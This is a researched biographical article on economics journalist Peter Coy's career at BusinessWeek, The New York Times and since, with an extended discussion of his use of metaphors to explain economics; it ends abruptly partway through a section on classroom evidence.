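# Peter Coy: career of an economics journalist at BusinessWeek, The New York Times and since

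## What did Peter Coy do before joining The New York Times?

Peter Coy is an American business and economics journalist who spent most of his career at BusinessWeek (later Bloomberg Businessweek), then wrote for the Opinion section of The New York Times. He now freelances and writes Economics for Everyone, a Substack newsletter that Reletter's *Economics for Everyone* page lists as free and twice-weekly. His book explaining economic ideas through metaphors is due from W. W. Norton in April 2027, according to BulkBookstore's *Economics without Numbers* listing.

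Coy worked as a reporter for about four decades before joining the Times, nearly all of that time for two employers. He came to economics late and more or less by accident.

### From Cornell to the Associated Press

Coy earned a B.A. in history from Cornell University, according to *Peter Coy*, a profile from about 2012 on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. He also took one year of economics. He worked on the student newspaper, the Cornell Daily Sun, where he was editor-in-chief as a senior.

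Coy told the careers podcast How Much Can I Make?, in *Careers, Money, And The Economy Explained* (2026), that he had gone through college without knowing what he wanted to do for a living. Then he realized that his work on the newspaper was already a job of sorts and that somebody might pay him for it. He looked for work at New England papers, including those in Worcester, Hartford and New Haven, at a time when papers of that size still had large newsrooms. The Republican in Waterbury, Connecticut, hired him as a general assignment reporter, who covered whatever came up that day.

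He stayed a year and a half. In 1980 he moved to the Associated Press, a US news agency, and started as an editor in its bureau in Albany, New York. He then went to Rochester as the AP's correspondent.

Coy became a business reporter in Rochester. He was responsible for covering all the area's news for the AP, but much of it came from companies. Kodak had its headquarters in the city, Xerox had large operations there, and Bausch & Lomb and the glassmaker Corning were also in his area. By 1985 the dollar had become very expensive against other currencies, which was a serious problem for exporters like Kodak. A roll of film priced in dollars cost foreign customers more, and Kodak's earnings in marks or yen converted into fewer dollars. The company wanted the dollar brought down, and its chairman invited Coy in for an interview to make the case. Coy, who had taken two semesters of economics,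 now had to explain exchange rates to the public.

During that period Coy heard the term "J-curve," decided that he had to understand it, called economists until he did, and wrote it up. He was still bringing it up in 2026. The J-curve is the tendency of a country's trade balance to get worse after its currency falls, before it gets better. Suppose Americans buy 100 Japanese cameras a month at the equivalent of $100 each and sell $8,000 of goods abroad. The monthly deficit is $2,000. If the dollar drops so that each camera costs $120, orders already placed do not change, so the import bill rises from $10,000 to $12,000 and the deficit doubles to $4,000. Later, buyers react to the new prices. If Americans cut back to 80 cameras, and foreigners who find American goods cheaper raise their purchases to $9,000, the deficit shrinks to $600. Plotted over time, the balance dips and then climbs past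 where it began, roughly in the shape of a J. For a company in Kodak's position, this meant that a weaker dollar, even if Washington delivered one, might not improve the trade balance for some time.

An editor in New York noticed the interest. In 1985 the AP brought Coy to Manhattan as a business news writer, and he held that job until the end of 1989.

### Four posts at BusinessWeek

Coy joined BusinessWeek, then a weekly published in New York since 1929, as telecommunications editor in December 1989 and became technology editor in October 1992. The months come from the notice that Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, ran when the Times hired him. He moved to the economics staff as associate economics editor in 1997 and became economics editor in 2001, according to ITIF. He stayed on that beat until he left for the Times in July 2021, 31 years and seven months after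 he arrived, which is why some notices list his tenure as 32 years and others as "nearly 32."

The word "editor" in these titles is a little misleading. Many American magazines give it to a senior reporter responsible for a subject, and according to Talking Biz News, Coy also held the title of senior writer. He has described a writer's working week. The issue closed on a Wednesday, and on Thursday or Friday the staff met to plan the next one and pitch stories. Coy pitched to his own editor, who then pitched to the editors above. He could not start some articles before Monday because the news had broken over the weekend. Occasionally, something happened on a Wednesday morning and he had to write a whole article by that evening.

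His title came with the expectation that he would think of story ideas himself. Coy told How Much Can I Make? that reporters should know more about their beat than their editor does, and that a reporter who only takes assignments doesn't know the beat well enough. He spent most of his time reading and interviewing people, then wrote fairly quickly at the end.

The career profiles list no article from Coy's eight years covering telecommunications and technology, and no early one on computing, automation or AI. This gap matters because mobile phones spread and the commercial internet arrived during those years. The closest is "The Creative Economy," an essay BusinessWeek published on August 28, 2000, when Coy was associate economics editor.

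It opens with Adam Smith, who distrusted corporations and thought they bred carelessness and waste. In Smith's day governments rarely granted corporate charters. A century later corporations took over, because only they could supply the scale that railroads, steel mills and refineries needed. A blogger reposted the essay in *Creative Economy* (2010) to see how its predictions had fared after ten years. *Which companies will thrive in the coming years?* (2007), on another blog, has a longer extract that includes the main prediction. The essay said that the industrial economy was giving way to one that ran on ideas, and that the traits that had suited corporations to the twentieth century could cripple them in the twenty-first, while companies that prized ideas above everything else would win.

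This is hard to score as a forecast because it gives no date and no measure to test it against. The 2007 blogger credits the piece to BusinessWeek without naming a writer, so it is better evidence of the magazine's economics coverage in the last months of the dot-com boom than of Coy's own opinions.

### The housing bust

There is no such doubt about who wrote what on the collapse of the American housing market. Coy covered the story early and was criticized for it from both sides.

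The first complaint about Coy was that he was too gloomy. While house prices were still rising, the luxury homebuilder Toll Brothers said in a press release that it remained optimistic but might be heading into a period of more moderate price increases. Coy wrote an online column about it for BusinessWeek, with a headline about whether this was a red alert or a wake-up call and a subheading that the boom was probably ending. The Columbia Journalism Review, which critiques the work of the press, thought this was a lot of alarm to base on one mild sentence from one company. The objection was fair given the evidence Coy had, but he was right about the housing market.

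In February 2008 Coy went much further in "Housing Meltdown," an article claiming that American home prices could drop another 25 percent on average before they hit bottom. KNPR, the public radio station in Las Vegas, had him on the air to discuss it, and the program page, *Peter Coy, Economics Editor, Business Week* (2008), names him as the article's author.

*Housing Meltdown?* (2008), a post by a blogger who was already pessimistic about housing, reproduces the core of the reasoning. Over the long run, American house prices had grown by only 0.4 percent a year after inflation, or about 4 percent a decade. During the boom, they had risen far above that trend. A further fall of 25 percent over two or three years would return them to it, at about their 2000 level after inflation. That fall would reverse a rise of about a third, which was roughly how much of the boom's increase remained.

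A known weakness of this kind of argument is that a trend line can be used to estimate where prices should end up, if the past is any guide, but gives very little indication of when they will get there or what will move them. Prices did keep falling, but they did not bottom out until 2012, later than the two or three years given in the article.

The second complaint was that all this came too late. BusinessWeek's cover story had said that some economists were beginning to talk about a 25 percent decline. The economist Dean Baker replied at The American Prospect that some economists had been talking about it for five years, but that BusinessWeek, like most large news outlets, had chosen to quote others who did not understand the housing market. Baker was criticizing the magazine as a whole. The charge is weaker against Coy personally, because his Toll Brothers column had suggested that the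 boom was probably over, though it did not warn of a crash. Baker is right that the business press mostly gave its readers the views of economists who misunderstood the market.

By the summer, Coy was writing about the causes of the fall in house prices as well as its size. *The Housing Abyss* (Coy and Der Hovanesian, 2008) argued that the worst might be yet to come, because the forces pushing prices down were gaining strength and the remedies were weak. The Federal Reserve had already cut its main interest rate to 2 percent without rescuing the market. On June 25 it hinted that it would cut no further because it was growing more worried about inflation. The other possible source of help was Congress, where a housing bill was on its way.

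According to the summary of the cover story in CJR's *Housing Ain't Seen Nothin' Yet* (2008), the bill would reach only about half a million borrowers. Meanwhile, lenders with claims on the same borrower could not agree on easier terms, and more and more homeowners could not keep up their payments or had stopped trying. The story also included an opposing view from Alfred DelliBovi, president of the Federal Home Loan Bank of New York, who told the magazine that low prices were already drawing in new buyers.

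CJR called the summer article a good cover story this time, with a minor complaint about one statistic, from an industry survey in which half of all foreclosed houses had significant damage. It credited the writers with not blaming that damage on angry former owners, as The Wall Street Journal had done. The summer article is the stronger of the two from 2008 because it explains why the market was failing to correct itself, while "Housing Meltdown" relied mostly on a chart. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed less than three months after the summer article appeared.

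The crisis also led to regular radio appearances for Coy. In a newsletter issue that Reletter lists, he recalls a 2008 call from Jim Levine, a literary agent who had heard him on the air and liked how he explained things.

### After the sale to Bloomberg

The recession that Coy was covering nearly put the magazine out of business. By the start of 2009 advertising revenue had fallen by a third, and that summer the owner, the publisher McGraw-Hill, was looking for a buyer. Bloomberg L.P., the financial data and news company, bought BusinessWeek late that year. It reportedly paid no more than $5 million and took on the debts of the magazine, which was losing around $60 million a year. Bloomberg put its name on the cover, hired Josh Tyrangiel from Time as editor and redesigned the magazine in 2010.

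Coy remained economics editor under the new owner, and the magazine stayed a weekly for as long as he worked there. The new owner had a large news operation, and Coy wrote for bloomberg.com as well as the printed magazine, according to a profile that the New York Financial Writers' Association posted during his time at the Times. In print, he often contributed to cover stories and to Opening Remarks, the essay at the front of the magazine. Six people ran the magazine between his arrival in 1989 and his departure.

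The guest listings of WNYC, New York's public radio station, give a fair idea of what Coy covered in these years. He discussed the tax deal between President Obama and Senate Republicans in December 2010, and the monthly jobs report several times. In December 2011 he talked about the German economy, on which he had just written an article, and two months later about spending cuts in Greece. Later topics included the government shutdown of 2013, long-term unemployment, Puerto Rico running out of cash and, in October 2018, possible alternatives to the dollar. The Federal Reserve was a frequent topic, and over his career Coy has interviewed all of its best-known leaders since the early 1980s, from Paul Volcker to Jerome Powell.

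Coy still dealt with technology at times. In April 2012 he was on the program of a conference about innovation and economic growth that ITIF organized with two other policy groups. In 2013 he wrote an essay for Nieman Reports, Harvard's magazine about journalism, on how Bloomberg Businessweek used metaphors.

Coy's later articles took on broader economic questions. In "The Great Inflation Mystery" (2018), he argued that central bankers do not understand what causes inflation and can neither measure it properly nor control it, according to *Peter Coy*, a page on getAbstract, which sells summaries of books and articles. This was a bold argument for an economics editor who had been interviewing such officials for decades. "Seven Fixes for American Capitalism" (2019) proposed reforms drawn from the political right, the left and Europe.

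In August 2019 he also wrote an article marking 40 years since "The Death of Equities," a BusinessWeek cover story that was one of the magazine's most famous mistakes. The 1979 story declared the stock market finished as a place for ordinary savers, three years before the market began one of the longest rises in its history. ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of peter coy* includes his article in a reading list for an investing podcast.

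### Honors and offices

Coy has two documented honors, both as a finalist and both announced in 2014, and no documented fellowship. The Society of American Business Editors and Writers named him a finalist for magazine commentary in its *2013 Best in Business Honorees*. The judges liked the way he looked beneath the headlines for financial angles that readers might not have considered, and added, "His reporting is original, and the writing is clear." Dan Primack of Fortune won the category. The other finalist was Paul Barrett, a colleague of Coy's at Bloomberg Businessweek, for work on gun control.

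The Gerald Loeb Awards are among the best-known prizes in American business journalism. In 2014, the judges chose Coy's columns as one of four finalists in commentary, from more than 480 entries across all categories (Talking Biz News, 2014). Matt Levine, then at Bloomberg View, was also a finalist. Peter Goodman of The Huffington Post won (Talking Biz News, *Loeb Award winners for 2014 announced*, 2014).

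Coy also served on the board of the New York Financial Writers' Association. He was a member in 2021, when the association announced that he was leaving Bloomberg Businessweek for the Opinion section of the Times.

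## What did Coy do at The New York Times and after leaving it?

The Times hired Coy in July 2021 for a product it had not yet announced. In an internal memo, Kathleen Kingsbury, the editor of the Opinion section, and two colleagues asked staff to keep the hiring of Coy and the critic Jay Caspian Kang within the department for a few weeks. The memo reached the news site Insider almost at once, as Roush (2021) noted in *NY Times hiring of Coy is for newsletter project*.

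### Newsletters for subscribers only

The Times announced the project in August. It included seven new Opinion newsletters, and Coy's covered business and economics. According to The New York Times' *Times Newsletters Director Announces Changes* (2021), the other writers were Kang, the linguist John McWhorter, the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, the Anglican priest Tish Harrison Warren, and two people who already hosted Times podcasts, Kara Swisher and Jane Coaston.

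From August 16, only Times subscribers could receive these newsletters. The rule now also covered some older ones, including those by the columnists Paul Krugman and Jamelle Bouie, according to Axios's *NYT doubles down on subscription newsletters* (2021). Subscribers paid nothing extra. A digital subscription started at $1 a week and rose to about $200 a year after the first year, according to BusinessLive's *New York Times moves newsletters behind paywall to boost subscribers* (2021). The paper's most popular newsletters, such as The Morning, stayed free because they were effective at bringing readers to the rest of the site.

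Alex Hardiman, the company's chief product officer, called the plan "both a retention play and a conversion play" in Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is making about a third of its newsletters subscriber-only* (2021). The Times had just passed 8 million subscriptions, but 100 million people had registered an email address with it, and some of them might pay to keep a newsletter they liked. As for retention, almost half of subscribers opened a newsletter each week, and Hardiman said that people who received newsletters were far more likely to keep paying. Newsletters probably don't explain all of that loyalty, because the people who sign up for them are those who already like the newspaper.

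The Times had tried to sell its opinion writing before. TimesSelect, which began in 2005, charged for access to columnists and editorials, and a later subscription covered only Opinion, but the company abandoned both. This time it included the opinion writers' work in the full subscription package.

Substack, which lets writers sell newsletters directly to readers and takes 10 percent of the proceeds, had been offering Times writers advances well above their salaries. When Axios asked whether the project was a response to Substack, Hardiman called it a natural step in a long-term strategy. But earlier that year a memo to Times staff had described Substack and Twitter's newsletter service as "direct competitors," so the rivalry must have mattered. Hardiman also pitched the Times on price, saying that $15 or $20 a month might buy three separate newsletters elsewhere, while $17 bought everything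 at the Times.

Coy told How Much Can I Make? that the Times had lured him away from Bloomberg by offering him more money.

### Three issues a week

Coy was an opinion writer, a rank one step below columnist at the Times. He and Krugman were the two Opinion staff members who covered economics, and they worked together on some projects.

The newsletter came out three times a week for most of its run and later twice. The schedule was demanding because Coy spends more time on research than on writing. He recalled that he was basically working all the time, including in the passenger seat of a car with a Wi-Fi hotspot. He also got more feedback from readers than anywhere else in his career. They had chosen to sign up, and many of them knew a lot. They told him what he had left out and gave him some of his story ideas.

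Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper with an English edition, reprinted many of the columns, so some of Coy's work reached people who didn't subscribe to the Times. In the first few months he wrote about whether early retirees would go back to work, whether polls had overstated Covid vaccinations, and whether profiteering was behind inflation. He blamed a wave of canceled flights over the winter break on both the airlines and the Omicron variant. When three economists won the Nobel in 2021 for methods of telling cause from coincidence, he began his column by mentioning a T-shirt reading "Master of 'Metrics" that he had never worn because he didn't think he deserved to.

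Coy later wrote about Apple's App Store, the decline of the social network Friendster as a warning to Elon Musk, and an argument for protecting everyone's income from inflation the way Social Security payments are protected. In many issues, he started from something in the news, explained the economics behind it, cited economists he had interviewed or read, and then gave his own opinion, often that both sides had a point.

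### Trade, banks and inflation

Coy's January 2022 column, *Can Free Trade Work for Everyone?*, shows how he handled a dispute. Glenn Hubbard, a former chief economic adviser to President George W. Bush, had a new book defending open markets. In 2001 Hubbard had argued against tariffs on imported steel because they would cost steel buyers far more than steelmakers would gain, but he failed to persuade Bush.

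Coy broke the textbook case for free trade into three steps. Trade makes countries richer by letting each specialize in what it does best. Some people lose from it, for instance when cheap imports wipe out their jobs. But the gains are big enough that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. He accepted the first two steps but criticized the third because the winners rarely compensate the losers in practice. Congress set up a program in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to imports, but Hubbard concedes in his own book that the government approved no requests until 1969. Hubbard wanted to improve on this with measures including wage insurance, retraining accounts and money for community colleges. Coy thought these ideas were worthy but that skeptics would find them lukewarm.

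He then turned to one of those skeptics, Oren Cass, a conservative who wants the government to support manufacturing. Cass argues that countries create their advantages rather than discover them. Coy agreed, and pointed out that Japan and South Korea had no natural advantage in electronics. But he objected that industrial policy has a poor record, partly because companies learn to use it to enrich themselves. He concluded that neither side was fully persuasive.

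The criticism of Hubbard is serious, though this can look like fence-sitting. "The winners could compensate the losers" means only that the gains are large enough to cover the losses, but voters in a town that has lost its factory care whether anyone actually compensates them. Coy did not say what he would do instead.

Coy had to write his Silicon Valley Bank column much faster. Federal regulators took over the bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and Coy explained the failure in *How to Understand the Problems at Silicon Valley Bank*, with help from three finance professors.

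He started with the Federal Reserve, which had raised the top of its target range for interest rates from 0.25 percent to 4.75 percent in a year. Darrell Duffie of Stanford told him that the speed was the problem. When rates rise slowly, depositors hardly notice that their bank is paying them too little, and the bank has time to replace its old loans and bonds with higher-yielding ones. This time banks had to pay more for funding while still earning the old rates, and the bonds they might need to sell had lost value. If a bank owns a $100 bond that pays 1.5 percent a year and has ten years left, the bond will sell for only about $80 once new bonds pay 4 percent. The bank gets the full $100 if it can hold the bond for those ten years, but it takes a loss if it has to sell early to repay depositors.

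Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did want their cash. Many were companies and investment funds, which watch interest rates closely and hold far more than the $250,000 federal insurance covers. Such depositors have good reason to withdraw their money at the first rumor, even if they think the bank is sound, because others may withdraw first. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago called the bank "the slowest antelope in the pack." Anat Admati of Stanford said that banks would be less prone to runs if they borrowed less and relied more on shareholders' money.

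This explanation holds up well for one written on the first day. Coy was a little easy on the bank's managers, though, because he treated the bond losses mostly as a problem for banks in general. The managers had put an unusually large share of the bank's deposits into long-dated bonds while rates were low. Coy also raised the possibility that the government would insure all deposits without limit, and noted that taxpayers would not like it. That weekend regulators guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at a second failed bank, Signature, but not at other banks.

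Coy kept returning to inflation. He had argued at Bloomberg Businessweek in 2018 that central bankers did not understand it, and by April 2024 he had much better evidence. In *Our Inability to Predict Inflation Is an Embarrassment to Economics*, he listed three surprises in a row. Few economists had expected inflation to climb as high as it did in 2021 and 2022, when it peaked at 9.1 percent. Few of those who had expected this thought inflation would come down so fast without a long slump, but it was below 4 percent by June 2023. Then it stopped falling, and in March 2024 it was still 3.5 percent.

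Most forecasters rely on the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low. If customers want more than companies can produce, prices rise, and so do wages as employers compete for workers. Coy had been reading a book by Jeremy Rudd, an economist at the Fed, who thinks nobody has a convincing theory of why the relationship holds or why it shifts over time. Coy also cited Servaas Storm, a Dutch economist who considered the standard models useless. Storm was attacking a paper by Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. They had found that wages did not drive the pandemic inflation but warned that wages would matter more if the job market stayed tight. Storm replied that American workers, few of whom belong to unions, lack the power to demand big raises.

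Coy put this to Blanchard, who strongly disagreed. An overheating economy is bound to put some pressure on wages and prices, Blanchard wrote back, and a relationship that changes over time still exists. Coy thought this made sense at a high level, but his own complaint was about measurement. The models depend on how fast the economy can grow without causing inflation and on what inflation rate people expect. Nobody can observe that growth rate, and it isn't clear whose expectations count.

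Coy admits the column's weak point, which is that Blanchard used standard theory to warn of inflation in 2021 and was right, although he underestimated how bad it would get. The evidence therefore supports a milder claim than the headline, that the models can get the direction right and still be useless on size and timing. Coy also suggested that the March figure was probably a blip and that the markets had overreacted. He was right, as inflation fell to 2.4 percent by September.

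He did worse at predicting recessions. In late 2022 Coy wrote that interest rates gave the clearest sign of a coming recession, and he interviewed Arturo Estrella, one of the first economists to show that they could signal one. Lenders normally want a higher rate for a ten-year loan than for a three-month one. When short-term rates are higher instead, it is usually because investors expect the economy to weaken and the Fed to cut rates in response. Short-term rates had risen above long-term ones before every American recession for half a century, but this time no recession followed. Many other forecasters made the same mistake. Coy admitted in 2026 that he had stuck with his prediction too long while others backed off, and that he had conceded only about a year earlier.

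### The end of the newsletter

The last issue came out on February 7, 2025. Kingsbury had told the staff in January that the newsletter would end, in a note that Roush (2025) quoted in *Coy's economics newsletter at NY Times to end next month*. She praised the newsletter's range, "from Social Security to his necktie collection," and the way Coy took on readers' questions about subjects such as taxes, congestion pricing, climate change, artificial intelligence and insurance.

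The note, as Roush quoted it, gives no reason for Coy's departure. Coy gave none either when he talked about his career in 2026, though he said that the Times paid well and that he had been happy there. Krugman had left in December 2024, so Opinion lost both of its staff writers on economics within about two months. Krugman told CJR (2025) that the paper had wanted to take away his newsletter or have him write less often, but that is not evidence of why Coy left.

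### The Free Press and Substack

Less than five weeks later, on March 12, 2025, Coy published an article in The Free Press, an online news and opinion outlet founded by the former Times opinion editor Bari Weiss. The article was about Wall Street's discovery that President Trump would not necessarily support it. Coy had published at least seven more pieces by January 2026, including one on whether AI stocks were a bubble.

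Most of the articles were about the economic effects of government policy. In April 2025 he argued that the worst thing about Trump's tariffs was the uncertainty. A company that doesn't know whether it will face a 10 percent or a 50 percent tariff next month has good reason to delay building a factory, so investment can fall before any tariff takes effect. In July he asked why investors were selling drilling stocks and buying solar and wind stocks when Trump's budget law favored fossil fuels. Later articles dealt with the $20 billion American bailout of Argentina, the new "Trump Accounts" for children's savings, and the policies of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, which Coy thought would hurt small businesses more than billionaires. He also debated gold's merits as an investment with the financial writer James Grant.

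His view of tariffs had changed little since the 2022 column. He told How Much Can I Make? that temporary, targeted tariffs can be useful, for example to protect goods that matter for defense or to get another country to drop a subsidy. He thought broad tariffs meant to raise revenue were a mistake, partly because they fell on Canada and the European countries that the United States needed as allies against China's trade practices.

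Teach Economics, a podcast of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, introduced him as a freelance contributor to the Times. He has written for other outlets too, including Tech Icons, a British publication. He told the podcast's host about his article for it, which was on why central bankers find it hard to communicate. They do because the same speech has to reach both economists who study their every word and a public that barely knows the Fed exists.

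Coy writes most regularly in Economics for Everyone. In *What we're about*, he describes its purpose as applying economics to major current problems and looking for solutions. In late November 2026, Reletter listed it as two years old with 89 issues, so it began around the time he left the Times and has averaged a little under one issue a week. The pace has picked up, with the latest five posts appearing in about two weeks.

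Those posts stray further from economics than a Times editor might have allowed. One was about a documentary on the 550,000 Jewish Americans who served in the Second World War. Another, on the death of the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, recalled how he came around to John Maynard Keynes's ideas in 2009 despite finding Keynes's most famous book full of puzzles and loose ends. When Jensen Huang returned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia less than two weeks after resigning, Coy wrote that he had covered a lot of boardroom upheavals "but never one like this."

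Coy does not yet earn anything from the newsletter. He told How Much Can I Make? that many writers give some posts away to attract readers and charge for the rest, but he was keeping all of his free for now. Krugman also moved to Substack and had more than 400,000 readers there by early 2026, some of them paying.

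## How does Coy explain economics without mathematics?

Coy explains economics mostly through metaphors, comparing unfamiliar ideas to things readers already understand, such as a bathtub or an engine. He told Teach Economics that he never set out to work this way, but when he was struggling to get an idea across, a metaphor, usually someone else's, turned out to be the best way to do it.

### The case for metaphor

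He defended the habit in *Staggering Drunks and Fiscal Cliffs*, an essay that Nieman Reports published in June 2013. During the 2008 financial crisis, BusinessWeek had pictured Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, as Lenin, as a Dutchman trying to plug a leaky dike, and as a human printing press with new bills coming out of his mouth. In Coy's later stories, Bernanke kept a lighthouse, took a bubble bath and, covered in soot, tried to restart a broken-down cruise ship. Coy argued that these images explained the crisis in a way charts and statistics couldn't. From the printing press, for instance, readers can see at once that the Fed creates money and doesn't have to collect it from anyone. The image is inaccurate about the method, since the Fed mostly adds to banks' electronic balances, but most readers don't need that detail.

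Coy also argued that nobody, including economists, can avoid metaphors. The term "liquidity" describes money as a fluid. John Maynard Keynes blamed the Great Depression on "magneto trouble," a fault in one electrical part that stops the whole car. Coy cited Mary Morgan of the London School of Economics, who holds that economists' metaphors lead to analogies and then to models, often in the form of equations. The equations won't correct an error in the original metaphor.

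Readers already have pictures in their heads, and Coy thought statistics would make no impression on them unless he offered a better picture. He quoted Stephen Shepard, a former editor-in-chief of BusinessWeek: "You can't beat something with nothing."

He also cited two studies. One analyzed a CNBC program whose anchors tended to say that stocks "jumped" on good days but "got caught in the downdraft" on bad ones. People who heard active metaphors like "jumped" were more likely to expect the trend to continue. In the other, people who read a text likening criminals to wild animals wanted to lock them up, while those who read about crime as a virus wanted to clean up their communities. Later attempts to repeat the crime experiment had mixed results. Even taken at face value, both findings are about persuasion rather than understanding. One day's rise in the stock market is little help in predicting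 the next day's, so the people who heard "jumped" came away with a worse understanding of the market. Coy accepted that a metaphor, "like a handgun," can do good or harm.

He returned to the subject on January 3, 2026, in a talk called *Teaching Economics Through Blueberry Pie and Cobras* at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association in Philadelphia. Coy, who has a history degree, told the economists he was there to learn from them. He said people who tune out at "diminishing marginal utility" understand what happens at a buffet with unlimited seconds, where each plate is less enjoyable than the last.

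Coy uses a bathtub to explain stocks and flows. The water in the tub is a stock, and what runs in or out is a flow. Companies' unsold goods are also a stock. If warehouses hold $100 million of steel in January and $110 million in December, only the $10 million increase counts toward that year's gross domestic product, and economists class it as investment. That would surprise a student who thinks investment means buying shares. Coy quoted a textbook by the Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw on how teachers first have to correct the everyday meanings students bring to words like "investment" and "capital."

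### Blueberry pie

Two of the stories in the talk illustrate harder ideas. Coy tells the first as a legend about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he picks apple. She comes back and says there is also cherry. He says that in that case he'll have blueberry.

The joke works because, if Morgenbesser likes apple better than blueberry, the option of cherry might give him a reason to switch to cherry, but not to blueberry. Economists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third.

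Groups easily break the principle, even when everyone in them is sensible. Suppose nine diners vote on which pie to share. Five prefer apple and four prefer blueberry, so apple wins. Then the waitress mentions cherry, which two of the apple voters like even more. Blueberry now wins with four votes to apple's three and cherry's two, although no diner has changed their mind about apple and blueberry. Coy compares cherry to a third-party candidate who enters a race late and takes votes from the front-runner.

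In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved what Coy describes as a guarantee that this problem will cripple any system for combining people's preferences into one group ranking. That is a little too strong. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no rule can do all of the following for every possible set of preferences:

- produce a consistent ranking
- put one option above another whenever everybody does
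- compare two options using only people's views of those two
- avoid making one person a dictator

A rule can therefore avoid the blueberry problem if it gives up something else. The diners could vote separately on each pair of pies, and then cherry could not affect the choice between apple and blueberry. But three diners might rank the pies differently: one apple, blueberry, cherry; another blueberry, cherry, apple; and the last cherry, apple, blueberry. Apple then beats blueberry two to one, blueberry beats cherry two to one, and cherry beats apple two to one, so the group has no favorite.

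The pie story makes one of Arrow's conditions easy to remember, but it can't explain the theorem itself, which is that the conditions conflict. To see why they conflict, a student needs an example like the three diners.

### Cobras

The cobra story is about incentives. The British colonial government in India wanted fewer venomous snakes in Delhi, so it paid people for dead cobras. Some people began breeding cobras for the money. When officials found out, they stopped paying, and the breeders released their now worthless snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before.

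Coy introduces this as a story, says "whether or not that is true," and moves on to a case he considers better documented, which he got from a Freakonomics podcast. Bogotá tried to reduce traffic by restricting when people could drive according to the last digit on their license plates. Those who could afford it bought a second car with a plate ending in a different digit and drove every day.

The officials in Delhi wanted fewer live cobras but paid for dead ones. That works as long as people can get dead cobras only by catching wild ones. Once breeding a cobra costs less than the bounty, people can hand in bred snakes without reducing the number in the streets. Coy calls the cobra effect a cousin of Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a pattern in the data tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control.

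"Cousin" is about right. Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops being informative, which doesn't necessarily make anything worse. In the story, the count of dead cobras became useless as soon as the breeding started, but the city's problem grew only after officials canceled the bounty and the breeders released their snakes.

The cobra story is an example of a bad incentive, not strictly a metaphor, because it doesn't describe one thing in terms of another. Coy uses "metaphor" loosely, for parables, jokes and paradoxes as well as comparisons, so research on metaphors in the narrow sense may not apply to all of his material.

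### When metaphors mislead

Coy told Teach Economics that a metaphor captures some essential feature of its subject and that writers should avoid taking it where it doesn't apply. He has not always followed this advice. In 2010 he compared the euro to ununquadium, an element with 114 protons that Russian scientists had made around the time of the currency's launch. The force tearing its nucleus apart is greater than the force holding it together, and Coy thought the same might be true of the euro. But a currency union, unlike a nucleus, can lend money to its members. European governments and the European Central Bank stepped in to hold the euro together, and no country has left.

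In the talk, Coy also quoted a metaphor that Henry Paulson, then the US Treasury secretary, used in 2008: if people know you have a bazooka, you may not have to take it out. Paulson wanted the power to rescue the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he expected that having it would calm investors. Congress gave it to him in July, but he had to use it in September, which Coy did not mention.

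Coy's own example of a misleading metaphor is belt-tightening. A family in financial trouble should spend less, and politicians often claim that a government should do the same. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, compared herself to a thrifty Swabian housewife. Coy objects that one person's spending is another person's income. In a January 2013 cover story, he described a plumber who saves money by going without a haircut, so the barber can no longer afford a plumber. If every household in a closed town earns $1,000 a month and spends all of it, and then each tries to save $100, spending falls to $900 per household. Income therefore falls to $900 too, and nobody has saved anything. Keynes called this the paradox of thrift. Coy concludes that a government should borrow and spend in a slump to make up for the missing demand.

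Instead of comparing the economy to a family, the cover story compared it to an engine stuck in low gear, which needs a mechanic more than a disciplinarian. According to Roush (2013), in *Journalists are suckers for good economics metaphors*, Coy first wrote about an underused machine, then refined the image with his editor, Josh Tyrangiel.

Coy answers the general objection the same way. In the 2026 talk, he quoted the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who wrote that "unexamined metaphor is a substitute for thinking" but that banishing metaphors is impossible. Coy's advice was to "replace bad metaphors with good ones."

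Explaining economics without mathematics is hard. In late 2012, American politicians and reporters called the automatic tax increases and budget cuts due on January 1, 2013, a "fiscal cliff." Coy credited Bernanke with coining the term, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) more accurately said that he had popularized it. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fiscal Whatchamacallit* criticized leading newspapers for adopting the image uncritically when "the cliff is not a cliff at all." Most of the damage would have built up over months, and Congress could have reversed it. Writers proposed "fiscal hill," "fiscal curb" and "fiscal showdown," but none came into common use.

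The linguist George Lakoff, whom Coy quoted in 2026 on how deeply metaphor shapes thought, addressed that failure in *Why It's Hard to Replace the 'Fiscal Cliff' Metaphor*. Lakoff argued that the way metaphors work in the brain makes it hard for people to trade one for another. Coy's experience fits this argument. More than a decade after he proposed the mechanic, he told Teach Economics that politicians still use belt-tightening "all the time."

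The other difficulty is deciding which metaphors are bad. Coy told the economists that the belt-tightening claim is "simply not true" because governments need to spend more in a recession. Many economists agree, especially when interest rates are near zero and the central bank can't cut them much further. Others would rely mainly on the central bank, or worry that government borrowing raises interest rates and crowds out private investment. Some argued after the 2008 crisis that smaller deficits could help growth by reassuring businesses, an idea that Paul Krugman ridiculed as the "confidence fairy." And a government that nobody will lend to, like that of Greece in 2010, has to cut even in a recession.

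The engine metaphor still describes a deep slump better than the family metaphor does, because the family metaphor leaves out that spending is also income. But the engine metaphor fits only when the economy has spare capacity. When it doesn't, more spending mainly raises prices, and a reader who has only the metaphor can't tell whether the country has capacity to spare.

### Does it work in a classroom?

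Coy ended the 2026 talk by claiming that "research proves it." Of the five studies he quoted, only one, as he described it, compared teaching with metaphors to teaching without them.

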